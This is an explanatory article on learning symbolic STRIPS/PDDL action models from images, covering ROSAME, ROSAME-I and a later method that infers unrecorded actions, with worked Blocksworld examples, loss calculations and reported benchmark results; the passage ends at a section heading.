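# Learning symbolic world models from images, and what readable models offer human oversight

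## Symbolic world models and the problem of learning them from images

A world model predicts how the state of the world changes when an agent takes an action. A symbolic world model describes states with named facts, such as "block A is on block B", and gives actions explicit conditions and consequences. Such models come from AI planning, in which a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced the standard formalism in 1971 as the input to the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver (STRIPS), a planner at SRI International. The formalism itself is now usually called STRIPS.

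For decades, people wrote these models by hand or had programs learn them from records already written in symbols. More recent work starts from images. Given camera footage of an arm moving blocks, for example, a program has to work out which facts hold at each moment and how each action changes them. The result is a short text that a person can read, and many of the people who build such models say this makes them easier to inspect and verify than a neural network doing the same job.

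### Facts, actions and the next state

A predicate is a named property or relation with slots for objects. For example, on(x, y) means that x sits directly on y. Filling the slots with particular objects gives a proposition, such as on(A, B), which is true or false. A state specifies whether each proposition is true or false at one moment. In practice, a state is written as a list of the true propositions, and the rest are taken to be false.

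An action schema is an action with variables in place of objects, such as stack(x, y). Replacing the variables with blocks gives an action that an arm can carry out, such as stack(A, B). Each schema has three lists: preconditions, which must be true before the action is possible; add effects, which become true when it happens; and delete effects, which become false. The lists for all the schemas make up the action model.

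Prediction is then simple set arithmetic. Write s for the set of propositions that are true now, and Pre(a), Add(a) and Del(a) for the three lists of an action a. The action is possible in s if every member of Pre(a) is in s, and the next state is

(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

Applying an action removes its delete effects from the state, then adds its add effects. Facts on neither list stay the same. This convention keeps the models short, because a schema for moving one block can leave out the blocks that stay put.

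Plain STRIPS permits some odd models, for instance ones in which an action adds a fact that its own preconditions already require. The learning methods usually forbid this. Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, assume that an action never adds one of its preconditions and never deletes anything except its preconditions. Under those two restrictions a predicate can play one of only four roles in a schema:

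- it is not involved;
- it is an add effect;
- it is a precondition that the action deletes;
- it is a precondition that the action leaves true, which planning researchers call a prevail condition.

The conference tutorial *Representation learning to act and plan* (Bonet and Geffner, 2026) includes a delivery domain with a simple prevail condition. To pick up a parcel, the agent must be at the parcel's location, and the agent is still there afterwards. Learning an action model means choosing the right role for each predicate in each schema.

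### Blocksworld with five blocks

Blocksworld is the standard toy problem in planning research. Five blocks, A to E, stand on a table, singly or in towers, and an arm can hold one block at a time. Five predicates describe the scene: arm-empty, which has no slots; clear(x), which means x is not in the arm and has nothing on top of it; on-table(x); holding(x); and on(x, y). The table lists the four action schemas. Every precondition becomes false once the arm has acted, so the middle column lists both the preconditions and the delete effects, and there are no prevail conditions.

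| Schema | Preconditions, all of them also delete effects | Add effects |
|---|---|---|
| pickup(x) | arm-empty, clear(x), on-table(x) | holding(x) |
| putdown(x) | holding(x) | arm-empty, clear(x), on-table(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | arm-empty, clear(x), on(x, y) |
| unstack(x, y) | arm-empty, clear(x), on(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) |

Take a state in which A sits on B, D sits on C, and B, C and E stand on the table. Nine propositions are true:

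arm-empty, clear(A), clear(D), clear(E), on(A, B), on(D, C), on-table(B), on-table(C), on-table(E)

The action unstack(A, B) needs arm-empty, clear(A) and on(A, B), and all three are there. Remove them, add holding(A) and clear(B), and the next state is

holding(A), clear(B), clear(D), clear(E), on(D, C), on-table(B), on-table(C), on-table(E)

The action pickup(A), by contrast, was impossible in the first state because on-table(A) was false. In the second state, the arm can only put A on the table or stack it on B, D or E.

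Planners read such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues created in 1998 so that the entrants in a planning competition could all work from the same files. A domain file holds the predicates and schemas. A separate problem file names the objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL the last row of the table looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
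  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (arm-empty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (arm-empty)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (on ?x ?y))))
```

Later versions of PDDL added numbers, durations and much else. The methods for learning from images mostly stay with the STRIPS core.

With five blocks, the learning problem involves 36 propositions and 50 actions. The propositions are one for arm-empty, five each for clear, on-table and holding, and twenty for on(x, y). Xi and colleagues leave out propositions such as on(A, A) because a block cannot sit on itself. The actions are five pickups, five putdowns, twenty ways to stack and twenty to unstack. For n blocks, there are (n + 1)² propositions and 2n² actions. The 36 propositions have 2³⁶ possible combinations of true and false, about 69 billion, but five blocks and an arm can be in only 866 of these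 states because the propositions constrain one another. For example, if A is on B, then B is not clear.

The action model is much smaller. A schema can refer only to its own variables, so pickup(x) can involve only arm-empty, clear(x), on-table(x) and holding(x). That gives four pairs of schema and predicate, and putdown(x) gives another four. Each of the two schemas with two variables has nine pairs: arm-empty, then clear, on-table and holding for each block, then on(x, y) and on(y, x). The learner must therefore find the role of 26 pairs. Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, use the same count and note that 18 of the 26 have a real role in the correct model. The other eight are "not involved". Each pair has four possible roles, so there are 4²⁶ candidate models, or about 4.5 million billion, and one of them is the model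 in the table.

### Adding a sixth block

Adding a block F to the table brings the totals to 49 propositions and 72 actions, but the four schemas don't change, because they use the variables x and y, and F can fill either one. A model written with variables like this is called a lifted model. Kikaj and colleagues ran their experiments with five to eight blocks. Across that range, the number of propositions grew from 36 to 81 and the number of actions from 50 to 128, while the 26 pairs stayed the same.

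A propositional model has no variables, so it gives the preconditions and effects of each concrete action separately. For five blocks, it must specify the role of 36 propositions in each of 50 actions, and none of these 1,800 entries covers a sixth block, F. Latplan, which Masataro Asai and colleagues have developed since 2017, learns propositional models from pairs of images. As Xi and colleagues point out, what it learns applies to one fixed set of objects and does not carry over to a problem with different ones.

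With lifting, we can also learn more from the same data. When the arm picks up A in one recording and B in another, both events are evidence about the same four pairs, whereas in a propositional model they would be evidence about two unrelated actions.

A lifted action model transfers to problems with new objects, but the perception component typically does not. That component estimates from a camera image which propositions are true, and it typically has one output per proposition, or 36 for five blocks. Adding a sixth block, F, requires no change to the action schemas, but the perception component has not been trained on F and needs more work to handle it.

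### The neural alternative

Most current research on world models instead uses neural dynamics models, which are neural networks that predict the next state as a vector, a list of numbers that have no individual human meanings. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact example with about 15 million parameters in two parts. An encoder turns an image into a vector, and a predictor uses that vector and an action to compute the vector of the next image. Training reduces the distance between the predicted vector and the encoder's vector for the real next image, and a second term in the loss stops the encoder from mapping every image to the same point. To plan, the program tries out sequences of actions and chooses one whose final predicted vector is close to the vector of a goal image.

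Such a model has no list of preconditions to look up, and no entry in the vector is labeled on(A, B). The vector may well contain that information, but people can't read it directly and have to extract it. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) built stacks of up to four models of this type and trained separate small networks, called probes, to recover particular quantities from the vectors. In a simulated maze, the probes could recover the position of a four-legged walker at every level of the stack, but its body posture became harder to recover at higher levels.

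However, the neural model needs much less to train. LeWorldModel uses only recorded images and actions, so nobody has to decide beforehand that "clear" is a useful concept. It also handles continuous actions, such as pushing a T-shaped block a little to the left, which a list of true-or-false facts represents poorly.

### Why learn an action model at all

A four-row table is easy to write by hand. The usual argument for learning is that realistic domains are larger and messier, and that writing their models by hand takes experts a long time and invites mistakes. Xi, Gould and Thiébaux make this argument in their earlier paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Lifted Action Models from Visual Traces* (2024). However, learning helps only if preparing the training data takes less work than writing the model, and symbolic data take a lot of work too. For one version of Blocksworld, the same paper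 used 8,000 states, each with 36 propositions. Labelling them all by hand would have taken 288,000 true-or-false judgements to recover 26 roles. Images are appealing because a camera produces them with almost no effort.

Earlier methods learned from symbolic traces, meaning sequences of actions, states or both, recorded as symbols. They differ mainly in how much of the record they required. ARMS, which Qiang Yang, Kangheng Wu and Yunfei Jiang published in 2007, needed the predicates and a set of example plans with their initial states and goals. It turned these into weighted logical constraints and used a solver to look for the action model that satisfied as much of the total weight as possible. LOCM, by Stephen Cresswell and colleagues (2009), needed only the action sequences. It inferred both states and predicates by rules of thumb, so the result was not guaranteed to be correct or complete.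 FAMA, by Diego Aineto and colleagues (2019), treated the learning task as a planning problem and could sometimes work from only the initial and final states. However, its input had to be certain, so it could not use a classifier's 70 per cent confidence that A is on B.

The clean version of the problem, learning from symbolic traces, now looks close to solved. Bonet and Geffner report on SIFT, a 2025 algorithm that learns from action sequences alone and is proven to recover a model equivalent to the hidden one, given a rich enough set of traces. The models it learned from plain action sequences passed every verification test in 12 of 14 domains. It learned a version of Blocksworld with five predicates from a sequence of about 85 actions in 17 seconds. However, each recorded action must name every object it affects. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, the record must give the tile and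 both of the cells involved, not just "up". In the same tutorial, Bonet and Geffner describe learning from image sequences as challenging, with mixed results.

### What images add

A system that learns from images is given a visual trace, which is a sequence of images of successive states, with or without a record of the actions between them. In the easier settings, it also receives a list of the objects, along with the names and slots of the predicates and schemas. It must still work out which facts each image shows and what the actions do.

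Knowing either the facts in each image or the action schemas would make the other much easier to learn. A program that could read the facts off every image could compare the images before and after each unstack, see that holding and clear appear while arm-empty, clear and on disappear, and learn the schema's effects from a handful of examples. A program that had the schemas and the record of actions would need only one labelled initial state to compute every later state, as in the worked transition above. This would give it 36 labels per image for training a classifier, with no further annotation. The learner starts with neither the facts nor the schemas. Kikaj and colleagues describe the problem as two sources of uncertainty, one in the hidden states and one in the action model, that a learner has to resolve together.

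Comparing pixels does not solve this problem, because two pictures of the same state can look quite different. In the Blocksworld images that Xi and colleagues generated, a tower can stand at different places along the table. In one of the two image styles, the blocks are handwritten digits, and the handwriting varies.

The classifier and the action model can also both be wrong and still agree. Suppose the classifier reports the same facts for every image, and no action in the action model has any preconditions or effects. The action model then correctly predicts that the reported facts will never change, but both are useless. Xi and colleagues identify this empty model as a solution that a learner can fall into unless outside information, in their case a labelled final state for each trace, rules it out. Less extreme versions are harder to notice, such as a classifier that regularly misreads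 one predicate and a schema with a matching error.

A program also cannot try every combination and keep the best. Ten images of five blocks allow 2³⁶⁰ sequences of candidate states, a number with 109 digits, and the program would have to weigh each sequence against the candidate action models. Every method that learns action models from images therefore replaces the exact calculation with simplifications that make the joint problem tractable.

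## Learning from images when the actions are known

ROSAME (short for "neuro-symbolic action model learner"), which Xi and colleagues published in 2024, turns every true-or-false choice in the problem into a probability. This lets a program train the image classifier and the action model together by gradient descent. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, measures the error, works out how each adjustable number contributes to it, and changes them all slightly to reduce it. On its own, ROSAME learns schemas from recorded actions and estimated states, which can come from any source. ROSAME-I adds a neural network that estimates the states from images. Later methods by Xi and colleagues and by Kikaj and colleagues keep ROSAME's way of representing an action model but change other parts of the method.

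### Inputs and the final label

ROSAME-I needs five things:

- an image of every state in a trace except the last;
- the action that follows each image, with its objects, such as unstack(A, B);
- the names and slots of the predicates and schemas, with the types of object they accept;
- the list of objects in the scene;
- the final state of each trace, with every proposition marked true or false.

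The last item takes the most work to provide. For the larger Blocksworld set, with 800 traces of ten actions, it requires 28,800 true-or-false judgements, a tenth of what labelling every state would take. Xi and colleagues leave out the image of the final state because an image with its label would be an ordinary supervised example for the classifier. In practical use, there would be no reason to discard that image.

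The label rules out the empty model because the final states differ from trace to trace. In one, A ends up on B, and in another, the arm is still holding A. A classifier that reports the same facts for every image is therefore wrong at the last step of most traces.

The label also keeps the symbols readable, since nothing else in the data connects the name arm-empty with an arm that is empty. Suppose the classifier's output for arm-empty were high exactly when the arm held a block. The learner could make arm-empty an add effect of pickup and a deleted precondition of putdown, and every predicted transition would still match the classifier's outputs. A person reading those schemas would wrongly conclude that picking up a block empties the arm. A few final states labeled with the correct value for arm-empty are enough to contradict this inverted meaning.

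### The ideal calculation

Ideally, the learner would choose the action model and the classifier that together make the data most probable. In their 2026 paper, Xi and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as

ℓ(M, θ) = Σⱼ log Σₑ Pr(e | τⱼ; θ)

Here M is a candidate action model, θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the classifier, and τⱼ is the j-th visual trace. The inner sum adds up the probabilities that the classifier gives to every sequence of states e that M allows. The sum is small if M has a wrong effect, because the sequences it allows then fit the images poorly. It is also small if the classifier misclassifies the images, because its probability then falls on sequences that a sensible M forbids.

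For five blocks, the exact calculation needs a probability for each of the 2³⁶ combinations of facts at every step, and the connections between steps, and must compare up to 4²⁶ action models. Gradient descent can't search the action models directly because it works by small changes, and a schema either deletes a fact or doesn't.

### Three relaxations and what they lose

The 2026 paper lists three relaxations, two of which it takes from ROSAME. The first splits the trace into separate steps, as the 2024 formula also does. The classifier processes one image at a time, and the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its states. This ignores the link between successive states. Suppose that in each of two successive images, the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 to E being on the table and 0.5 to E being on D. Between the two images, the arm picks up A. The product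 gives a probability of 0.25 to the sequence in which E is first on the table and then on D, although nothing touched E.

Training partly restores this link by comparing neighbouring steps. But as Kikaj and colleagues note, each comparison only makes two neighbours consistent, so evidence from an image many steps away has no direct influence. This limitation matters little when every image shows the whole state, but much more when something blocks the camera's view.

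Next, each state becomes a vector of 36 separate probabilities, one per proposition. This keeps the classifier a manageable size, but its output no longer shows which propositions are true together. In the same example, exactly one of on(E, D) and on-table(E) is true, but the classifier can only output 0.5 for each. If we treat those probabilities as independent, there is a 25 per cent chance that E is in both places and a 25 per cent chance that it is in neither. ROSAME has no built-in rule that a block can be in only one place, so the classifier has to learn this from the data.

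The last relaxation replaces the discrete action model with a probability distribution over action models. Each of the 26 pairs of schema and predicate gets four probabilities, one per role, so 104 numbers describe a distribution over the 4²⁶ candidates. The next state becomes an expected next state, which blends the predictions of different models. If the pair of pickup(x) and on-table(x) has probability 0.5 of "deleted" and 0.5 of "not involved", a block that was certainly on the table gets a value of 0.5 for being there after the pickup, which no ordinary schema would predict. After training, the program picks the most probable role for each pair and writes out an ordinary schema. If the probabilities are still close together at that point, small chance differences in training determine which role it picks. The distribution also treats the pairs as independent, so it cannot represent that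 two facts are either both preconditions or both irrelevant.

### How the network represents the four roles

ROSAME treats learning an action model as a classification problem in which each pair of schema and predicate is assigned one of four roles. It uses one small neural network per schema. Before training, the program draws a vector of 128 random numbers for each pair and then keeps it fixed. The vector only identifies the pair, so that the network can give a different answer for each one. The network's last layer produces four numbers and uses softmax to rescale them to positive values that add up to one.

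Blocksworld has four such networks, with 26 input vectors in total. The counting formula in the 2024 paper gives 32 pairs instead of 26 because it also allows on(x, x). The 2026 version excludes on(x, x) by requiring the slots of a predicate to take different variables.

The later formulas use three sums of the role probabilities:

- the precondition probability, pre, is "prevail" plus "deleted", because both kinds of fact must be true beforehand;
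- the add probability, add, is that of "add effect";
- the delete probability, del, is that of "deleted".

Xi and colleagues store 104 numbers indirectly, in a network, because adjusting the probabilities directly is a hard optimization problem, and a network with far more parameters than necessary often makes the search smoother. The network may not be essential. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (Reiter, Gebler and Geffner, 2026) describes DIAS, which learns from symbolic states and adjusts similar probabilities directly. Given complete states and complete action records, DIAS learned 13 of 14 planning domains perfectly in all ten training runs. This is easier than learning from images, but the result suggests that gradient descent over role probabilities can work well without the extra network.

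To apply a schema to particular blocks, the program copies the schema's probabilities into vectors with one entry for each of the 36 propositions. For unstack(A, B), nine entries receive values, one for each of the schema's pairs. The other 27 are zero, so the action can neither require nor change those facts. When the set of blocks changes, the program only has to redo this copying, and the networks stay the same.

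### Predicting one fact by hand

Under ROSAME's rules, a fact is true after an action in two cases: it was true and the action did not delete it, or it was false and the action added it. Replacing "true" and "false" with probabilities gives the formula for each proposition:

next = current × (1 − del) + (1 − current) × add

The two terms can simply be added because a fact can't be both true and false beforehand.

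Take on-table(A) and the action pickup(A), partway through training. From the image before the action, the classifier gives on-table(A) a probability of 0.9. The network for pickup gives these probabilities for its role:

| Role | Probability |
|---|---|
| Not involved | 0.10 |
| Add effect | 0.05 |
| Prevail condition | 0.05 |
| Deleted precondition | 0.80 |

The delete probability is 0.80 and the add probability is 0.05, so

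next = 0.9 × (1 − 0.80) + (1 − 0.9) × 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.005 = 0.185

The learner assigns a probability of 0.185 to A being on the table after pickup. Most of this comes from the chance that A was on the table before and pickup does not delete that fact.

This formula also gives weight to cases that the planning rules forbid. It assigns a probability of 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.08 to on-table(A) being false while also being a precondition that the action deletes. The arm could not have carried out the action in that case, yet the formula counts it as an ordinary way for the fact to end up false. Kikaj and colleagues remove the forbidden combinations and rescale the rest, and they also forbid adding a fact that is already true. With the same numbers, their rule gives about 0.175. The difference is small here, but ROSAME's calculation only approximates the rules, so it needs a separate penalty to discourage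 the forbidden cases.

### The three losses

ROSAME has three losses, which are numbers that training is meant to reduce. Each is a mean squared error, the average of the squared errors for the individual propositions.

The prediction loss compares the computed next state with the classifier's estimate from the next image, or with the labelled final state at the last step, where there is no next image. The applicability loss penalizes preconditions that appear to be false. For each proposition it takes pre × (1 − current), which should be zero because the recorded action happened, so its preconditions must have been true. The prior-bias loss measures how far each precondition probability is from 1. Traces of successful actions often leave several roles equally plausible for a fact, so this loss biases the learner towards treating the fact as a precondition unless the data contain evidence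 against it.

For each recorded action, the total is

L = L_pred + L_app + λ × L_bias

The weight λ (lambda) is below 1 so that the preference for preconditions counts for less than the evidence. A second weight, γ (gamma), multiplies the prediction loss at the last step. In their main experiments, Xi and colleagues set γ to 10 and λ to 0.2 for five of the six test sets and 0.4 for the other.

In the on-table(A) example, if the classifier gives a probability of 0.05 in the next image, the squared prediction error is (0.185 − 0.05)², about 0.018. The precondition probability is 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85, so the applicability term is (0.85 × 0.1)², about 0.007. The bias term is 0.2 × (1 − 0.85)², about 0.005. The total is 0.030. If the network raises the probability of "deleted" to 0.95 and leaves the other 0.05 on "not involved", the total drops to about 0.010. Almost all of that is applicability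 loss, which the classifier can reduce by raising its estimate for the earlier image from 0.9 towards 1. The same losses therefore train both the classifier and the action model. They don't determine which should change when the two disagree, so both can drift towards a shared mistake.

ROSAME adds its preference for preconditions to the other losses with a fixed weight, so a strong preference can outweigh a small prediction error. DIAS, by Reiter and colleagues, instead removes any part of the preference's parameter update that conflicts with the update that improves prediction. In a test where the learner saw complete states but only the names of the actions, DIAS learned the exact model in 56 of 70 runs with this correction and in only 5 without it. A builder who adapts ROSAME could borrow the correction, though DIAS still needed a different preference weight in some domains to get its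 best results.

### How the label reaches earlier images

Only one state per trace has a label, but the classifier must learn to read the others too. The fixed zeros in the action vectors help it get started. If the last action was pickup(A), the schema can affect only 4 of the 36 propositions, and the formula leaves the other 32 unchanged. The final label therefore gives the correct values of those 32 propositions for the last image, even before the learner knows anything about pickup. After stack or unstack, it gives the correct values of 27.

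As the classifier gets better at reading the last image, its output becomes a more useful target for the image before, and so on back towards the start of the trace. Better estimates of the states on either side of an action also make its effects easier to identify, and the learner can use the roles it has identified to carry the remaining facts through the action. Xi and colleagues describe this as passing supervision from back to front. It's also a weakness, because an error near the end of the trace can spread backwards in the same way.

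### Results on the six test sets

Xi and colleagues first tested the action-model half alone, giving it the correct states. ROSAME recovered the human-written model exactly from ten traces of ten actions each in Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot with two grippers carries balls between two rooms) and Logistics (trucks and planes deliver packages). Training took less than a minute without a graphics processor.

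They then trained ROSAME-I on two kinds of images. The first three sets in the table below use grids in which handwritten digits and letters represent the objects. Each block keeps the same handwriting sample throughout a trace and gets a new one in the next trace. The grid classifier applies a small convolutional network to each cell and combines the results. The other three sets use computer-drawn scenes, and ResNet-18, a standard image network, processes each image as a whole.

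| Test set | Propositions | Traces | Actions per trace | Wrong roles | State accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, grid | 36 | 800 | 10 | 0 | 98.27% |
| Gripper, grid | 28 | 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 90.54% |
| Logistics, grid | 72 | 2,500 | 10 | 0 | 96.41% |
| Blocksworld, drawn | 36 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 97.78% |
| Towers of Hanoi, drawn | 91 | 70 | 5 | 1 | 99.64% |
| 8-puzzle, drawn | 330 | 300 | 5 | 4 | 99.79% |

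For the grid sets, the trace counts include the tenth of the traces that Xi and colleagues kept for testing. "Wrong roles" counts the pairs whose learned role differs from the one in the human-written model. All five wrong roles are extra preconditions that are harmless in valid states. Learning four of the six models exactly was a strong result for a method trained without labelled images.

State accuracy is the share of propositions that the classifier gets right when it treats any output above 0.5 as true. These percentages make the classifier look better than it is, because most propositions are false most of the time. In five-block Blocksworld, between 6 and 11 of the 36 propositions are true, so a classifier that always answered "false" would score between 69 and 83 per cent. In Towers of Hanoi, 42 of the 91 propositions say which of two objects is smaller and never change.

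Counting the mistakes per image is more informative. In grid Blocksworld the classifier misread about 0.6 facts per image, so many of its states were entirely correct. In Gripper it misread 2.6 of 28 facts per image, but the learner still found the exact action model. The learner can get the schemas right despite many misread facts because it uses evidence from hundreds of transitions for each role. But a planner that relied on this classifier to locate the balls would often start from a wrong state, however good its schemas were.

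Xi and colleagues generated the traces by choosing random actions, and some test images may also have appeared in the training data. They consider this a minor problem because no training image had a label. That is a fair defence of the claim that the label's information reaches earlier images, but a weaker reason to trust the accuracy figures as estimates for new scenes.

### Labels, weights and trace length

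To test whether the action model helps the classifier, Xi and colleagues used the drawn Blocksworld images to compare ROSAME-I with an identical classifier trained alone on labelled images. With the same number of labels, ROSAME-I's classifier was consistently more accurate, because each label also gave it information about earlier images in the trace. The separately trained classifier did better when both had the same number of images, since all of its images were labelled. ROSAME-I is therefore useful when images are easy to collect but hard to label.

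As the bias weight λ increased from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, results first improved and then got worse. Without the bias, the learner tends to miss prevail conditions. With too much of it, the learner can reduce the total loss by adding preconditions even when this makes the model explain the traces less well. A little bias helped even in Blocksworld, which has no prevail conditions, because it penalizes the empty model by giving schemas without preconditions the largest possible bias loss.

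The final-state weight γ worked well over a wide range, but a value of 1 was often too low. In a ten-action trace, nine of the ten prediction errors compare the learner's calculation with its own reading of an image, and only one involves a label. With γ at 1, a self-consistent mistake can therefore produce low error on nine terms and high error on only one. Raising γ to 10 gives the labelled step slightly more weight than the other nine combined.

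Longer traces generally helped because they contain more transitions. But in some domains, performance fell once the traces became long, because the labelled step had too little weight relative to the growing number of unlabelled steps. Longer traces will therefore probably need a higher γ.

These relationships also help diagnose problems during training. If the prediction loss is low between images but stays high at the final step, the classifier and the action model are consistent with each other but not with the label, and γ is probably too small. Schemas with hardly any preconditions or effects suggest that the learner has settled on the empty model. If a schema gains preconditions while its effects remain unclear, λ may be too large. If role probabilities never get close to 0 or 1, the learner is still relying on a blend, and the schema it finally writes out may predict worse than the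 blend did.

### Later tests of the method

Kikaj and colleagues reran ROSAME-I on versions of all six test sets, with three random starting points for each. With complete images, ROSAME-I got every role right in every run on Blocksworld and Gripper, matching the 2024 results. It averaged 17.67 correct roles out of 18 on Logistics and 91 out of 96 on the 8-puzzle.

Results on Towers of Hanoi were worse than the 2024 figures suggested. ROSAME-I averaged 12.67 correct roles out of 15 and found only 4.33 of the six pairs that have a real role in the correct model. Its mistakes were therefore not all harmless extra preconditions, because it also got some of the actual preconditions and effects wrong. The set has only 70 training traces of five actions each, so the outcome may depend heavily on the random starting point.

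The same team then added blocks to grid Blocksworld, still with complete images:

| Blocks | Propositions | Correct roles, of 26 | Correct among the 18 real roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 26.00 | 18.00 |
| 6 | 49 | 19.00 | 11.00 |
| 7 | 64 | 16.00 | 8.00 |
| 8 | 81 | 15.67 | 7.67 |

All four rows have the same correct schemas, and only the number of facts the classifier has to read grows. At every size, ROSAME-I got the eight "not involved" pairs right and made all its mistakes on the pairs that matter.

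In 2024, Xi and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about larger problems. They added packages to Logistics and increased the number of traces until ROSAME-I found the correct model. The amount of data it needed grew roughly in line with the number of propositions, while the number of possible states grew exponentially. The two findings are compatible if larger scenes need more traces. In that case, a trace count that works for five blocks may not be enough for eight. It is safer to learn the schemas in the smallest scene that shows every action and then apply them to larger scenes.

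Tests with symbolic states also show that the early success of the action-model half does not extend to every domain. In *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (2025), Stern, Lamanna and colleagues gave ROSAME ten error-free traces in each of 20 domains from planning competitions and averaged the results over five runs. ROSAME predicted the effects of actions perfectly in 13 domains. A planner using its learned models solved every test problem in nine domains, including Blocksworld, and none in five. With models learned by OffLAM, an algorithm for symbolic traces, the planner solved every test problem in 18 domains.

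This comparison somewhat disadvantages ROSAME. Stern and colleagues did not tune its settings, and they note that it was designed for uncertain observations, which their data did not contain. ROSAME's four roles also don't cover actions that can delete a fact that is not one of their preconditions. Such actions occur in two of the five domains where the planner solved nothing, but they can't be the whole explanation, because they also occur in the Satellite domain, where the planner solved every problem. AMLGym's *ROSAME* is an unofficial Python implementation that takes a domain file and a list of symbolic traces.

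Reiter and colleagues tested how much misreading DIAS can tolerate by randomly flipping the truth of an average of one proposition per transition, again giving it only the names of the actions. It still learned a delivery domain exactly in all five runs, but it never found the exact model in a three-action version of Blocksworld, where more data did not help. Unlike random flips, a classifier's errors tend to repeat. If the classifier confuses a handwritten 1 with a 7, it may do so throughout a trace. So although ROSAME-I learned an exact Gripper model from an inaccurate classifier, it may not do as well in other domains. Reiter and colleagues describe the accuracy of the models learned by ROSAME and its 2026 successor as limited. The 2024 paper was more favorable, reporting that its learned models often match or surpass those written by people.

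## Learning when the actions are not recorded either

ROSAME-I needs a record of every action and the objects involved, so either a person has to write down what the arm does or the robot has to log its own commands. In 2026, Xi and colleagues removed this requirement. Their method receives labels for the first and last states, but only images in between. It has to work out which action happened at each step while it learns what the actions do.

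### What the learner receives

A trace of three actions has four states. The learner gets the correct value of every proposition in the first and last states, and one image of each of the two states in between. As before, it also gets the list of objects and the names and slots of the predicates and schemas. Each image must show the whole state, and exactly one action must separate each state from the next. In ordinary video, most neighbouring frames show an action still in progress or nothing happening, so someone would first have to pick out frames that are one action apart.

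The paper's title calls these traces "unsupervised", but this refers only to the actions. Xi and colleagues used 2,000 traces of five-block Blocksworld with two labelled states each, or 144,000 true-or-false judgements, five times the 28,800 behind ROSAME-I's larger Blocksworld set. A simulator can produce these labels automatically, but a person working with a real camera might find it easier to write down three actions per trace than to label 36 facts in an extra state. Xi and colleagues did not test how few traces would be enough.

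The labelled first state partly compensates for the missing action record. ROSAME-I used that record to identify which facts the last action left unchanged, so it could copy most of the final labels to the previous image. Without the record, the learner doesn't know which facts those are.

### Averaging over every possible action

The method keeps the image classifier and ROSAME and adds a third network, the action predictor. For each pair of successive states, the action predictor takes the two lists of 36 probabilities and outputs a probability for each of the 50 possible actions. ROSAME computes its usual loss for each action as if that action had been on record, and training reduces the average:

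L̄ = Σₐ Pr(a | current, next) × Lₐ

Here Lₐ is ROSAME's total loss for action a. Gradient descent can lower L̄ by moving probability to actions that fit better, changing the schemas, or changing the state estimates.

The formula averages losses rather than predicted states, and the difference matters. Suppose the action predictor gives 0.5 to pickup(A) and 0.5 to pickup(E), and the classifier gives 0.5 to holding(A) and 0.5 to holding(E) in the next image. An average of the two predicted states would match the classifier's output on those facts, although no single action could produce it. Averaging the losses compares each action's predicted state with the classifier's output separately, so the mismatch still adds to the loss.

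### Why training gets stuck

In one example state, A sits on B, D sits on C, and B, C and E stand on the table. The arm picks up E. If the schemas and state estimates are already correct, the action pickup(E) has a loss of zero, not counting the prior-bias loss.

The action unstack(E, A) has two mismatches. It requires on(E, A), which is false, and it leaves on-table(E) true, although E is off the table in the next image. Everything else matches because unstack(E, A), like the correct action, ends with the arm holding E. Its loss is 2/36, or about 0.056. The action putdown(E) requires holding(E), which is false, and gives the wrong value for four facts in the next state, so its loss is 5/36, or about 0.139.

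The action predictor therefore quickly learns to tell lifting a block from putting one down, but it gets a much weaker training signal for telling pickup from unstack. Xi and colleagues found that confusing actions like these often trapped the predictor in local minima, solutions that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

The schemas also change during training, which makes the confusion worse. *Towards Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2025), an earlier workshop version of the work, describes an action predictor that labels every pickup as unstack. ROSAME then adjusts the unstack schema to fit these events, for instance by lowering the probability that on(x, y) is a precondition. This reduces the loss for the wrong label, and the action predictor assigns it a higher probability.

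The averaged loss is also slow to raise an action's probability once it is close to zero. The predictor's last layer is usually a softmax, so the adjustment to an action's score is proportional to the action's current probability. An action with a probability of 0.001 gets almost no adjustment, however well it fits.

### The locally best action as an extra target

To counter this, Xi and colleagues add a target that the program computes afresh at every step. For each action, it multiplies together two kinds of probability for all 36 propositions:

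match = predicted × next + (1 − predicted) × (1 − next)

satisfied = 1 − pre × (1 − current)

"Match" is the probability that ROSAME's predicted value for a fact agrees with the classifier's reading of the next image. "Satisfied" is the probability that the fact does not violate a precondition. The action with the largest product is the locally best action. The program adds logarithms instead of multiplying, which selects the same action. A second loss term, cross-entropy, trains the action predictor to give that action a higher probability. Its effect is strongest when the current probability is near zero, where the averaged loss has the least effect.

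Multiplying also makes a single contradiction matter more, because one badly wrong fact can bring a product close to zero but can add at most 1/36 to a mean squared error.

However, the calculation uses the same schemas and state estimates as everything else, so once the unstack schema has changed to fit pickups, unstack can come out best in this comparison too. Working locally is also a limitation, because the program considers each step without the rest of the trace.

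Even with this extra target, the networks alone learned a wrong action model on three of the six test sets. Xi and colleagues describe two problems. In collapse, the states, actions and schemas are consistent with one another but do not describe what happened. In a self-reinforcing error, wrong states, actions and schemas support one another so strongly that training can't correct them, even though they still conflict with the data.

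In the 2025 version, an extra network redrew each image from the predicted facts. This was meant to prevent collapse by making the facts retain what the image showed. The 2026 method drops that network and relies instead on a solver that the 2025 version introduced.

### The integer program

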